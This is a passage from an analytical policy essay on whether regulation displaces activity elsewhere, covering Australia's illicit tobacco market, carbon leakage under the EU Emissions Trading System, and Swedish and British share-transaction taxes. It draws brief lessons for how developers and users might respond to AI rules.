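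The reasons smokers gave Jones and colleagues help explain this. They bought illicit tobacco mainly because it was cheap and easy to get, and few mentioned attractive packs. Plain packaging removed the branding but did not change the tax, so buying a smuggled pack saved smokers about as much after the law as before it.

### Australia's tax rises

Australia also raised its tobacco tax, or excise, by 25 percent in 2010, then by 12.5 percent a year from 2013 to 2020 and by 5 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. By September 2025 it was almost A$1.50 a cigarette, or about $30 on a pack of twenty. A legal pack cost nearly $50 in early 2026, and smokers could easily find an illegal one for less than $15, according to Michael West Media's *‘Simple’ tax solution dismissed as illegal tobacco cure* (2026). The gap had widened because illicit prices had "remained relatively constant", in the words of the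 Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS), quoted in Macquarie University's *Four out of five cigarettes smoked in Australia are illegal*.

In June 2026 the ABS estimated that illicit products had grown from 12 percent of Australia's nicotine consumption in 2017 to 80 percent in 2025. Shteyman's *New data lights up enormity of tobacco black market* contrasted this with an estimate by the government's Illicit Tobacco and E-cigarette Commissioner (2025) that 50 to 60 percent of the tobacco market was illicit in 2024–25. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) estimated a much lower share, about 25 percent for 2023–24, in *Tobacco tax gap* (2025).

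The ATO estimated the illicit market from the supply side. It started with the amount of illicit tobacco it believed had entered the country undetected in 2015–16 and adjusted that figure each year for changes in the gap between legal and illicit prices. It then added seizures and an estimate of illegal crops, and subtracted everything that officials had seized. An error in the starting figure could therefore persist for years. In October 2025 the ATO declared its estimate unreliable because evidence from sewage suggested a much larger market.

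That evidence came from the University of Queensland. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *National Wastewater Surveillance of Illicit Tobacco and Vaping Use Trends in Australia*, explain the method. The body converts most nicotine into two other chemicals, cotinine and hydroxycotinine, and excretes them. Their concentration in sewage shows how much nicotine people have consumed, but not whether it came from a cigarette, a vape or nicotine gum. To measure tobacco alone, the researchers looked for anabasine, a chemical specific to tobacco. They multiplied its concentration by the flow of sewage, divided by the number of people living in the area, and converted the result into cigarettes. Then they subtracted legal tobacco:

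illicit tobacco = all tobacco consumed (from sewage) − legal tobacco

Total consumption fell from 14,650 tonnes in 2017 to 10,300 tonnes in 2023, while illicit consumption rose from 1,350 to 3,400 tonnes. The illicit share grew from 9 to 33 percent.

The illicit estimate is what remains after the subtraction, so a small error in the total changes it a lot. If Australians had consumed 10 percent less tobacco in 2023 than the sewage estimate, the illicit amount would have been 2,370 tonnes, about 30 percent lower, and 26 percent of the total. People also excrete anabasine at different rates, and for much of the period the researchers could test for it only in samples covering about a fifth of the population.

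Wang and colleagues lacked public sales data, so they took their figures for legal tobacco from an industry-funded report by FTI Consulting. Since 2019, that report's estimates of illicit tobacco had been lower than the estimates from sewage. The industry's consultants now appeared to be underestimating the illicit market, whereas Gallagher and colleagues had documented exaggeration.

The commissioner subtracted legal imports from consumption too, but the latest consumption data were from 2022–23. She estimates that illicit tobacco made up 50 percent of consumption if smoking continued to decline after that, 55 percent if it stayed level and 60 percent if it rose. That is 3,887 to 5,972 tonnes of illicit tobacco, against 3,975 tonnes of legal tobacco. One of her inputs was the ATO's estimate for 2022–23, made with the method that the ATO no longer trusts.

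The ABS compared nicotine in sewage with supermarket and tax data. *How illegal tobacco is messing up Australian economic data*, by the economist John Quiggin (2025), explains that the ABS wanted to measure household spending because illegal sales had grown so large that they were distorting the national accounts. The ABS total includes vapes, nicotine pouches, patches and gum. *The Illicit Tobacco Crisis in Australia*, by the opposition parties' Coalition Taskforce to Tackle Illegal Tobacco, gives an ABS figure of 69 percent for a scope and period comparable with the commissioner's.

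| Estimate | Period | What it covers | Illicit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATO | 2023–24 | Tobacco | About 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2023 | Tobacco | 33% |
| Illicit Tobacco and E-cigarette Commissioner | 2024–25 | Tobacco | 50–60% |
| ABS, in Coalition Taskforce to Tackle Illegal Tobacco | Comparable with the commissioner's | Comparable with the commissioner's | 69% |
| ABS, in Shteyman | 2025 | All nicotine products | 80% |

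The ABS's figure of 80 percent is 25 percentage points higher than the commissioner's middle figure of 55 percent. Matching the scope and period of the two estimates removes 11 of those points. The other 14 must come from differences in data and method, probably including her assumptions about smoking since 2022–23. The estimates still differ on the size of the illicit market, but all of them show that it grew substantially.

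### Why 1.67 is not the displacement rate

Suppose Australians consumed 100 units of nicotine in 2017, 88 of them legal and 12 illicit. The ABS estimates that total consumption had grown by 40 percent by 2025. That makes 140 units, 28 of them legal and 112 illicit. Legal consumption fell by 60 units and illicit consumption rose by 100. If the tax rises had caused both changes, the displacement rate would be 100/60, or 1.67.

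But this compares two years, not Australia with and without the tax rises. The population grew by 14 percent over the period, so if each person's habits had stayed the same, Australians would have consumed about 100 legal units and 14 illicit ones in 2025. Actual legal consumption was 72 units lower than that and illicit consumption was 98 units higher, so the rate drops to 1.36.

Vaping makes the calculation harder because when someone who has never smoked takes up an illegal vape, illicit consumption rises but legal consumption doesn't fall. Australia has never allowed shops to sell nicotine vapes to the general public, and since July 2024 only pharmacies may sell vapes of any kind. On the taskforce's figures, illicit tobacco makes up about 64 percent of all nicotine, or 90 of the 140 units, so about 22 of the 112 illicit units are something else, mostly vapes. Leaving those out would reduce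 the original 1.67 to about 1.3. That may be too large a correction, because some smokers took up illegal vapes when the tax made cigarettes so expensive, and their vaping does count as displacement.

Other corrections would raise the rate. Smoke-free laws and health campaigns also reduced smoking, so some of the fall in legal sales would have happened without the tax rises. If these measures accounted for 20 of the 60 units, the tax rises would account for only 40, and the rate would be 100/40, or 2.5.

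Weak enforcement may have caused part of the illicit growth. The commissioner says gangs moved into tobacco partly because the penalties are lower than for other illicit goods. Fines for illicit tobacco and vapes came to $27.6 million in 2024–25, less than 1 percent of her lowest estimate of illicit tobacco profits. If gangs would also have expanded under a lower tax, some of their extra sales should not count toward the displacement rate.

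The comparison also depends on its end date. According to Wang and colleagues' figures, legal tobacco fell by 6,400 tonnes between 2017 and 2023 while illicit tobacco rose by 2,050 tonnes, a ratio of 0.32. That isn't a causal estimate either, but by 2023 much of the lost legal trade seemed to have disappeared instead of moving to illegal sellers.

They also found that the illicit share had stayed at around 30 percent since 2020. The surge came afterwards, when the annual tax rises were smaller. Some of the apparent jump may be due to the change in method. But if the jump is real, the size of each year's tax rise cannot explain it. The price gap may already have been wide enough by 2020 to make a national network of illegal shops profitable, and the network may have taken several years to build.

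Even a true displacement rate above 1 would not show that the taxes had made Australians smoke more. The Parliamentary Budget Office (2026) noted that the smoking rate in the main household survey had fallen to 7.8 percent in 2025, whereas the ABS found rising nicotine consumption. Smokers may be under-reporting, or fewer people may be consuming more nicotine each, some of it from vapes. The head of the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission has also linked the illicit trade to 200 firebombings and at least three murders, harms that measures of nicotine consumption do not include.

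The companies gave much the same warning about plain packaging as about taxes, but the two policies changed smokers' incentives very differently. Plain packs did not affect how much a smoker could save by buying illegally, while repeated tax rises increased the saving to more than $35 a pack. Buying illegally also became easy. A study of tobacconists in 2013 found that only about 3 percent offered to sell chop-chop. In the 2025 household survey, 57 percent of people who bought branded illicit tobacco said they had bought it from a tobacconist, according to AIHW's *Daily smoking rates have fallen over the past 20 years* (2026).

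A prediction that has often been wrong can therefore become right when the price gap and enforcement change. The industry's mistake about plain packaging was weak evidence that it would be wrong about a tax of $30 a pack. Whether the tobacco record applies to an AI rule depends on how much users would gain by switching to an unregulated supplier and how likely the authorities would be to stop that supplier.

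### Lower taxes or stronger enforcement

Economists who favour a lower excise argue that the tax created the profits that drew organised criminals into the trade. The premier of New South Wales, Chris Minns, has also called for a cut. In August 2026 the Liberals, the main opposition party, proposed cutting the excise by 80 percent, shortly after the right-wing One Nation party proposed a 75 percent cut.

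The public-health scholar Simon Chapman called such proposals "commercially illiterate" in *Lowering tobacco tax for dummies* (2026). An 80 percent cut would take about $24 off the excise on a pack of twenty and another $2.40 off the 10 percent sales tax charged on top. If companies and shops passed on the whole saving, a $50 pack would cost about $24, still well above $15. Even abolishing the excise would only bring the price down to about $17, and illegal sellers could cut their prices in response.

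A lower tax could shrink the illicit market even if it didn't close the price gap, since some smokers will pay extra for a legal product and smaller profits might persuade some gangs to leave. But cheaper legal cigarettes would probably also lead to more smoking, so the tax cut could still do more harm than good.

The commissioner, Amber Shuhyta, told a New South Wales inquiry in February 2026 that the evidence did not show excise to be "the sole or primary driver" of the problem. She pointed out that countries with very different taxes also have large illicit markets, and she wants tougher penalties, stricter licensing of shops and more intelligence sharing. Cancer Council Australia's *New ABS estimates on illicit nicotine show need for urgent enforcement crackdown* also calls for stronger enforcement, and for more help to reduce demand. Economics for Health's *Cutting the Tobacco Excise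 Won't Stop the Illegal Trade* (2026) likewise argues against the opposition's cut. Britain's experience gives that argument some support, because its illicit market shrank for years even though it also taxes tobacco heavily.

But Australia's enforcement has so far not stopped the illicit market from growing. Authorities seized a record 2,244 tonnes of illicit tobacco in 2024–25, up from 478 tonnes in 2016–17, and the Border Force has said that it "can't seize this problem away". Shuhyta also acknowledged that she had no evidence of how much difference a lower price would make, so neither her doubts about a tax cut nor the opposition's hopes for one have been tested.

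Closing illegal shops may work better than seizing shipments. The assistant customs minister, Julian Hill, said in June 2026 that there was "very early evidence" of nicotine users returning to legal products in states such as Queensland, which can close illegal shops and penalise their landlords. Because the excise is the same throughout Australia but powers to close shops differ between states, researchers could test this by comparing legal sales in Queensland with those in states with weaker powers, before and after the closures began. They would have to account for smokers who cross a state border to buy. The comparison could not measure the effect of a tax cut, which would apply in every state at once.

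## Carbon pricing: predictions that factories would move abroad

Steelmakers and other energy-intensive industries warn that if Europe charges them for their emissions, production will move to countries that don't, and Europe will lose jobs without helping the climate. The European Union has charged for emissions since 2005 through the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), and most economists who have studied the effects found little sign of emissions moving abroad. But the EU gave industry most of its pollution permits free because of these warnings, and it is hard to know what would have happened if industry had had to buy them.

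Under the EU ETS, the EU limits the total yearly emissions of power stations, factories and airlines and issues a matching number of permits, called allowances. A company must hand in one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) it emits. It may receive allowances free or buy them at auction or from other companies, so the price depends on how scarce they are.

### From a carbon price to emissions abroad

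If making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of CO2 and an allowance for each tonne of CO2 costs €50, a European steelmaker that has to buy all its allowances pays €100 more per tonne of steel than a foreign competitor with no carbon price. If it raises its prices, some customers will switch to the competitor, which will make more steel and emit more CO2. If it absorbs the cost, its European plants become less profitable, and it has a reason to build the next one elsewhere. Economists call the resulting rise in foreign emissions carbon leakage. The pollution haven hypothesis is the broader idea that countries with weak environmental rules will specialise in polluting goods and export them to countries with strict ones.

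Leakage through trade occurs when existing foreign producers take sales from European ones. Leakage through investment occurs when companies build new capacity abroad instead of in Europe, and it may take years to affect emissions. A multinational that already has factories on several continents can also shift production between them without building anything. Researchers study these channels with different data, so a study that finds no change in trade may miss companies that are starting to build abroad.

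Some leakage involves no relocation. If Europe burns less coal and gas, world prices fall and other countries burn more. A carbon price can also reduce emissions abroad, which economists call negative leakage. This can happen, for instance, if a company develops a cleaner process for its European plants and then uses it everywhere.

A tonne of CO2 does the same damage whichever country it comes from. With activity counted in tonnes, k is 1 and s is 0, so the break-even displacement rate, L*, is 1. Leaving costs aside, a carbon price reduces global emissions as long as the leakage rate is below 100 percent. Dirtier foreign factories raise the leakage rate itself. If a European plant emits 100 tonnes less and a foreign plant emits 130 tonnes more to make the same goods, the rate is 130 percent.

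*Carbon leakage and the future of the EU ETS market* (de Bruyn, Nelissen and Koopman, 2013) gives the example of a steelmaker that moves from Britain to India. The EU's emissions cap stays the same, so other European companies can use the allowances the steelmaker no longer needs. Global emissions then rise even if the Indian plant is just as clean as the British one.

### What the models predicted

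Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed the evidence on such schemes worldwide. They found 79 studies and kept 64 after excluding ex post studies with a medium or high risk of bias. In the 25 ex ante studies with comparable estimates, leakage rates ranged from −8 to 90 percent, with a mean of 27 percent. Chen and colleagues warn against applying the mean to any particular scheme.

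Predicted leakage was lower for schemes that covered more of the world. The estimated leakage rate was almost 5 percentage points lower for every additional 10 points of global emissions under the carbon price. In one model, leakage from lost competitiveness fell from 28 to 3 percent if China joined the EU's efforts. Measures to prevent leakage, such as border charges, lowered the estimates by about 9 points.

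The type of model made an even bigger difference. Models of the whole economy gave leakage rates about 17 percentage points lower than narrower models, which often cover a single industry or the energy sector. Earlier reviews had found the reverse, so the result may depend on which studies the reviewers included.

Average leakage can also hide large differences between industries. *Trade Flows, Carbon Leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System* (Kuusi and Wang, 2022) cites a model of an American carbon tax with overall leakage of 7 percent but almost 60 percent for iron and steel. A steel company's warning about leakage could therefore be accurate for steel without being accurate for carbon pricing in general.

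### What the ex post studies found

Chen and colleagues also pooled the ex post results for each channel:

| Channel | Studies pooled | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| International trade | 3 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Transfers within companies | 4 | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Electricity trade between US states | 4 | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Investment | 4 | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

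These figures measure changes in such things as trade, power generation or the number of subsidiaries, so they are not leakage rates. The figure of 1.07 for investment means that companies subject to a carbon price invested more in places without one, not that leakage was 107 percent. The effects on trade and on transfers within companies were small and not statistically significant.

Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, tested whether the cost of emissions under the EU ETS had changed trade flows. If production had moved abroad, Europe should have imported more of the goods that had become costlier to make at home. They measured trade both in money and in embodied carbon (the CO2 emitted in making the traded goods) and found no evidence of leakage on either measure. But Kuusi and Wang point out that their data covered only 2004,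 2007 and 2011, so they could not have detected any leakage after 2011.

Kuusi and Wang found leakage in yearly data from 2000 to 2018 for 60 countries and 14 industries. They estimate that the EU ETS made imports about 4 percent more carbon-intensive and raised their total embodied carbon by about 12 percent. The effect on total embodied carbon was strongest from 2008 to 2012 and disappeared after 2013. That is odd if leakage grows as rules tighten, though allowances were very cheap for several years after 2013. Aichele and Felbermayr (2011) tested a broader policy, the 1997 climate treaty known as the Kyoto Protocol, in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*. They found that countries with binding targets under the treaty imported about 8 percent more embodied carbon from countries without them.

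German industry has repeatedly warned of leakage, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Little evidence of investment leakage due to EU emissions trade*. Koch and Basse Mama (2019), in *Does the EU Emissions Trading System induce investment leakage?*, checked whether German multinationals had invested more outside the EU. The EU ETS exempts smaller installations, so two similar companies can make the same product while only one of them needs allowances. Koch and Basse Mama matched such companies and used difference-in-differences to compare changes in their foreign investment. They estimated that the EU ETS lowered foreign investment by 0.2 percent on average.

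A small number of companies that could move more easily, because they had less money tied up in plant and machinery, did increase their investment outside the EU, by 52 percent with a margin of error of 47 points either way. According to *Little to no evidence for alleged industrial exodus due to climate policy* (2019), a statement from Koch's research institute, MCC, these companies were in relatively clean industries such as mechanical engineering and produced only 3 percent of German emissions under the EU ETS. Regulated companies as a whole also increased the number of their affiliates outside the EU by 28 percent, which may make it easier for them to move production later.

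MCC had good grounds for saying that the mass relocation predicted in company surveys had not happened. But it went too far in calling widespread fears of an industrial exodus "unfounded", because the average estimate was so imprecise that a sizeable rise in foreign investment remains possible. *Multinational corporations and the EU emissions trading system* also offers evidence against mass relocation. It found that the scheme had increased regulated companies' fixed assets by 11.1 percent on average, although some of that increase could be cleaner equipment bought to comply.

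### Emissions within multinational companies

A multinational can shift production in response to a carbon price more easily than most companies because it already has factories in other countries. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) used emissions data from 2007 to 2014 for 1,122 multinationals, including 261 with installations in the EU ETS. The companies had reported their emissions by region to the Carbon Disclosure Project, which collects such data for investors. Reporting was voluntary, but the European figures matched independently verified emissions fairly closely (a correlation of 0.88).

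The researchers looked at the share of each company's emissions that came from Europe. If regulated companies had been moving production out of Europe, their European share should have fallen relative to that of unregulated companies. The share did not fall in this way, even in the industries the European Commission considered most at risk. Regulated companies cut their European emissions by about 9 percent, and their emissions elsewhere did not rise significantly.

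Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also calculated how much leakage their data could have missed, and concluded that leakage accounted for at most about 14 percent of the companies' European emissions cuts between 2008 and 2014. This limit rules out the high leakage rates in some models, but it applies only to leakage within companies. If a European multinational lost customers to a Chinese rival, the rival's extra emissions would not appear in the data.

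### Electricity in the United States and pilot schemes in China

California and the northeastern states in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) put a price on power stations' emissions, while neighbouring states did not. A utility can use existing lines to buy power from a neighbouring state without building anything. Studies of RGGI found that power stations outside the scheme, mainly gas-fired ones, generated more after it began. Chen and colleagues' pooled estimate for all generation was not quite statistically significant, but their estimate of a small rise in coal-fired generation was significant.

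Total emissions can still fall despite this kind of leakage, because gas emits less CO2 than coal. If a coal plant inside the scheme emits 100 tonnes less and a gas plant outside it emits 45 tonnes more to replace that power, the leakage rate is 45 percent and total emissions fall by 55 tonnes. In one model, California's leakage rate was 45 percent. Another study estimated 42 percent, with the caveat that the total could exceed 100 percent once growing US coal exports and world gas production were included. One study attributed more of the switch to gas in those years to falling gas prices than to RGGI.

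China tested emissions trading in several regions before introducing a national scheme. Allowances in these pilots cost only about $5 a tonne on average, yet within about three years companies were investing more in other parts of China and abroad. Two studies also found that regulated companies had shifted emissions to unregulated sister companies. Moving work to another Chinese province is presumably much easier than moving it from Germany to Asia. But in Japan, companies covered by schemes in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama cut emissions at their unregulated sites too.

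These results suggest that the ease of moving can matter more than the size of the carbon price. A $5 price affected investment within China, while much higher prices had little measurable effect on Europe's heavy industry, whose plants are expensive and last for decades. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also cite a study of Italian manufacturers that found some leakage, with a small rise in new foreign subsidiaries and a larger rise in production at existing ones.

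Chen and colleagues count the German study as evidence of investment leakage, while MCC presented it as evidence against an exodus. Both readings are reasonable because some companies did invest more abroad, but those companies emitted very little. Researchers cannot calculate a leakage rate from investment figures unless they also know how many tonnes of CO2 emissions moved abroad with the investment.

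### Low prices and free allowances

European companies may have stayed because the EU ETS cost them so little. The price of an allowance fell from €24 in 2008 to €4 in 2013, and industry received most of its allowances free. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's Emissions Trading System* (2020) cites studies arguing that this protection prevented leakage.

The protection covered most of industry. In 2009, the EU classed 151 industrial sectors as at significant risk of leakage, based on their carbon costs and their exposure to foreign trade. They made up 60 percent of all sectors and 95 percent of industrial emissions. The calculation assumed that allowances would cost €30, but by January 2013 the price had fallen below €3. De Bruyn and colleagues repeated the calculation with a price of €12 and other updated assumptions, and only a third of sectors, with 10 percent of industrial emissions,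 qualified. Their work was for the European Climate Foundation, which supports climate policy. The EU later shortened the list, but the remaining sectors still produced 94 percent of industrial emissions.

According to the European Court of Auditors, the EU gave away more than 6.66 billion allowances between 2013 and 2020, while the price rose from less than €3 to about €25. At those two prices, the allowances would have been worth about €20 billion and €167 billion. *Carbon leakage*, by the campaign group CAN Europe, values the allowances that industry would receive at €50 billion, which works out at less than €8 each. Free allowances are now worth tens of billions of euros a year, according to the Clean Air Task Force's *EU Emissions Trading System* (2026). Companies therefore had a strong financial reason to warn about leakage whether or not they expected to move.

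In theory, free allowances are better at preventing closures than at preventing lost sales. A steelmaker that gets them based on past output can make less steel, sell the allowances it no longer needs and supply some customers from a plant abroad. It has the same reason to do this as if it had bought the allowances. But if it would lose its free allowances by closing the European plant, it has a reason to keep the plant open. So free allowances could explain why few factories left, but they are a weaker explanation for the lack of a clear effect on trade.

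One study tested the objection directly by comparing sectors that barely qualified for free allowances with those that just missed out. According to Kuusi and Wang, it found that free allocation had made little difference to trade. Sectors near the threshold may be less vulnerable than steel or cement, though, so the result may not apply to the most exposed industries.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues used the fall in allowance prices to test whether companies moved more emissions abroad when prices were high. They found no significant relationship overall. In one version of the test, higher prices were associated with a falling European share of emissions, but only for companies whose foreign operations faced relatively strict climate policies. If companies were escaping regulation, the effect should have been stronger where foreign policies were weak.

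Companies that pay more for energy than their foreign rivals are at a similar disadvantage to companies that pay a carbon price, but they don't necessarily receive free allowances. Studies of energy prices have generally found small effects on trade, and only in energy-intensive industries. This makes it less likely that carbon pricing would have had a huge effect without free allowances, although it also suggests that the most exposed companies had some reason to worry.

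### Whether the compensation matched the risk

Ralf Martin and colleagues (2014) surveyed about 800 manufacturers in six EU countries. According to Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, regulated companies were more likely than others to say that future carbon pricing might lead them to downsize in the EU, by up to 10 percent. The survey did not measure whether they actually did. Chen and colleagues cite Martin's team among researchers who argue that the usual measures of leakage risk miss important differences between industries and regions, and factors such as transport costs. For example, making cement emits a lot of CO2, but cement is heavy and cheap, so transporting it a long way can cost more than a foreign producer saves by avoiding the carbon price.

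The European Court of Auditors also concluded that the EU had targeted free allowances poorly. Every sector on the list received the same treatment, whereas California and Quebec distinguished between high, medium and low risk. The EU gave little weight to whether companies could pass the cost on to customers. Airlines could, but they still received free allowances. A company that receives free allowances and raises its prices to cover their value makes a windfall profit.

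An OECD study that the auditors cite found that regulated companies had performed better than comparable unregulated ones, which suggests that free allowances may have more than covered their costs. But not every company was necessarily overcompensated. The allowances could have kept a few companies from leaving the EU even if many others would have stayed without them.

### The carbon border charge

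The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) puts a similar carbon cost on imports, so that paying for emissions doesn't put European producers at a disadvantage to foreign producers. An importer of steel, cement, aluminium or fertiliser pays for the CO2 emitted in making it, at a price linked to that of EU allowances, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. In the earlier steel example, the importer would pay €100 per tonne of steel, the same as the European steelmaker. If the foreign producer had already paid €20 per tonne of CO2 at home, the importer would owe €60 per tonne of steel.

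Europe's carbon border charge is a market-access rule, which binds anyone who sells into a market, wherever the product is made. A steelmaker that moves abroad still faces the charge on whatever it sells in Europe. But the charge does not help European exporters, who compete in other markets against companies with no carbon price. A foreign steelmaker could also send the output of its cleanest mill to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. The charge also does not stop other countries from burning more coal and gas when Europe's lower demand makes them cheaper. In Chen and colleagues' analysis of ex ante models, border charges reduced the leakage rate by about 8 percentage points but did not come close to eliminating leakage.

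The EU planned to phase out free allowances for these industries by 2034 as it phased in the border charge. In July 2026, under pressure from industry, the European Commission proposed letting companies keep them longer, as CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* (2026) reports. The new end date would be 2038, according to *欧盟修订碳市场规则* (2026) from the Chinese business site Huxiu. From 2031, companies would qualify only if they planned to invest in cutting emissions within the EU, and they would have to return allowances if they moved capacity out of the EU.

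In *EU ETS amendments*, written for the campaign group Sandbag, Neder (2026) criticised the Commission and Peter Liese, the MEP leading work on the reform, for proposing more free allowances. Liese argued that industry needed the money to fund its own emissions cuts. On 1 December, EU governments and the Parliament provisionally agreed to strengthen the border charge (Council of the EU, *Carbon border adjustment mechanism*, 2026).

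### Applying the European results to a stricter rule

A plant that emits a million tonnes of CO2 a year would pay €1 million if allowances cost €10 and it got 90 percent of them free. It would pay €80 million if allowances cost €80, as they did in January 2022, and it got none free. Most of the European studies cover conditions closer to the first case, so they cannot show that companies would stay in the second.

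Leakage may not rise steadily with the carbon price. In a theoretical model by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, a low price causes a little leakage because it doesn't make developing cleaner technology worthwhile for a company. A higher price does, and emissions fall abroad as well if the company uses the technology in all its plants. At a still higher price, so much production leaves Europe that the company has less reason to develop the technology, and leakage returns. If the model is right, leakage measured at low prices could be a poor guide to leakage at high ones.

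Even so, the European evidence counts against the strongest version of the warning, that carbon pricing will drive industry away whatever protection it gets. Leakage within multinationals would have to be about seven times the upper limit that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found before it cancelled the companies' emissions cuts in Europe. The average prediction of 27 percent leakage is also far below the 100 percent that would cancel the cuts, though leakage in a particular industry could be much higher. A steelmaker that says it would leave without free allowances or a border charge could still be right.

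The companies' warnings helped bring about the protection that now makes those warnings hard to test. The same could happen with AI. If a government weakens a rule because developers threaten to leave, and they then stay, that doesn't show whether they would have stayed under the original rule. Withdrawing free allowances from some European industries before others would better test the warnings about carbon pricing. But the EU plans to bring in the border charge as it withdraws the allowances, so the results will mainly show how well the charge replaces the allowances as protection.

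## Finance, lending and online services: rules on activities that move easily

A steelmaker has to make its steel abroad to escape a carbon price, but an investor can escape a tax on stockbrokers by calling a broker in another country, and someone who dislikes an age check can open a different website. Several rules on such easily moved activities did displace them, but ease of moving does not determine the outcome by itself. Britain has taxed share purchases at 0.5 percent since 1986 without driving most of the trade abroad, and its cap on the price of payday loans produced little sign of a shift to loan sharks.

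### Sweden's tax on brokers

Sweden introduced its tax on share trades in January 1984. Investors paid 0.5 percent when they bought shares and again when they sold them. In July 1986 parliament doubled the rates, so buying and later selling cost 2 percent. Supporters of the tax disliked seeing bright young people earn so much for work that seemed unproductive, according to *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes* (Campbell and Froot, 1994). Parliament passed the tax over the objections of the finance ministry and business. The main economic reason was that the government needed revenue to reduce its deficit, according to *Throwing sand in the gears* (Barr and Sellin).

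The tax applied to the services of registered Swedish brokers. After the 1986 increase, an investor who bought and sold 100,000 kronor of Ericsson shares through a Stockholm broker paid about 2,000 kronor in tax. A foreign investor could trade the same shares through a London broker without paying the tax.

Many did. Umlauf (1993), in *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock-Market*, found that large proportions of trading moved to London when the rate doubled. For the eleven most heavily traded classes of Swedish shares, the proportion was about 60 percent. Campbell and Froot's figures start only in 1988, but they continue past the end of the tax. They show how much of the trading in large Swedish companies' shares took place in Stockholm, as opposed to London or New York:

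| Year | Tax on buying and selling | Stockholm's share, all shares | Stockholm's share, shares open to foreign owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2% | 61% | 47% |
| 1989 | 2% | 57% | 42% |
| 1990 | 2% | 56% | 42% |
| 1991 | 1% until December | 52% | 40% |
| 1992 | None | 56% | 50% |

These averages count every company equally, so they understate how much trading had left. Only 23 percent of trading in shares of Ericsson, the most actively traded company, took place in Stockholm in 1989. The averages also cover slightly different companies each year, which makes small changes unreliable.

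Foreign investors found the tax easiest to avoid. A group of large American institutions paid 1.36 percent in tax on buying and selling Swedish shares in 1987, about two-thirds of the official rate. By 1990 they were paying 0.26 percent, although the official rate had not changed. Yet Campbell and Froot found little evidence that foreign institutions had traded fewer Swedish shares overall, so the displacement rate for these investors must have been close to 1.

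The tax drove much of foreign investors' trading abroad, but Swedish investors were more likely to cut back on trading than to move it. To avoid using a Swedish broker, they had to set up a company or a home abroad, and the government charged them three times the normal tax on money they moved offshore. Barr and Sellin found that shares in small and medium-sized companies lost the most liquidity, the ease with which investors can find someone to trade with.

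Some of the trading might have moved to London even without the tax. The London Stock Exchange opened up to more competition in October 1986, three months after Sweden doubled its rates, and was also attracting trade in French and German shares. Sweden also removed its controls on moving money abroad, which made it easier to leave. But the American institutions' falling tax payments are hard to explain except as avoidance, and Stockholm recovered some of its trade after the tax ended. Its share of Ericsson trading rose to 41 percent in 1992.

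In January 1989, Sweden extended the tax to bonds and other debt, at much lower rates. The tax on buying and selling a bond with more than five years to run was only 0.03 percent. Even so, bond trading in the first week was about 85 percent below its average in the summer of 1987, before the government proposed the tax. Trading in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell later at a set price, fell by about 98 percent. Much of the fall in futures came before the tax took effect, so a study that used the last months of 1988 as its baseline would have missed that part.

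Little of the bond trading went abroad. Investors switched to untaxed Swedish substitutes, such as forward-rate agreements, which are private contracts that pay out much like futures. The finance ministry had expected 1.5 billion kronor a year from the tax on debt but collected about 50 million. Sweden abolished that part of the tax in April 1990 and the rest in December 1991.

Whether the share tax failed depends partly on its purpose. It raised no revenue from trades that moved to London. But if the aim was to have fewer talented Swedes working as stockbrokers, moving a trade to London served that aim about as well as preventing it.

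### Britain's tax on share ownership

Britain charges buyers of shares in British companies a 0.5 percent tax, called stamp duty. They pay it wherever the trade takes place, because the company will not otherwise register them as the legal owners. *Taxing Financial Transactions* (Matheson 2011) contrasts this with Sweden's tax on brokers. An American who buys British shares through a New York broker still needs the company to register the purchase, so changing brokers does not avoid the tax.

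The American institutions that had largely stopped paying Sweden's tax paid close to the full rate of Britain's stamp duty on shares. The duty raised £830 million in 1992–93 and an average of £3.3 billion a year in the decade from 2000. Britain exempts foreign companies' shares, so London can compete for trade in them. This helped London win Swedish business while Britain was taxing its own companies' shares.

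Investors have also avoided stamp duty by trading American depositary receipts, which are certificates issued by a bank that holds the underlying British shares. Trading the receipts incurs no duty, so since 1986 Britain has charged 1.5 percent, three times the normal rate, when shares go into such a scheme. In the second half of 1992, receipts still accounted for 16 percent of trading in British shares and receipts combined. Some of that trading took place in London, and trading in the United States made up about 9 percent of the total.

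A bigger gap in the tax is its treatment of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on a share's price. One popular type, the contract for difference, pays the investor the change in a share's price. No shares change hands, so no stamp duty is due. Matheson cites a figure that these contracts made up 40 percent of trading on the London Stock Exchange by 2009, and an estimate that only about 20 percent of share trading there was subject to stamp duty, partly because financial firms had exemptions. Contracts for difference let people bet with borrowed money, which magnifies their losses, so k in the break-even formula may be above 1 for this displacement, even though it stays within Britain.

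Stamp duty also discourages some trades altogether. In 1992, turnover in London, meaning trading volume relative to the value of British companies, was 62 percent of the American figure. The two markets differ in other ways, so the tax may not explain the whole gap. But Campbell and Froot used earlier estimates of how investors respond to trading costs to calculate that London's turnover was less than half of what it might have been without stamp duty.

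Two differences between the countries complicate the comparison. Sweden charged 2 percent on a purchase and sale, four times Britain's rate, so its investors had more to gain by leaving. London was also a much bigger financial centre than Stockholm, with more buyers and sellers to keep traders there. But the rate alone cannot explain the results, because a tax of 0.03 percent was enough to drive Swedish investors out of taxed bonds. And the American institutions could trade in London or New York in both cases, but doing so avoided only the Swedish tax.

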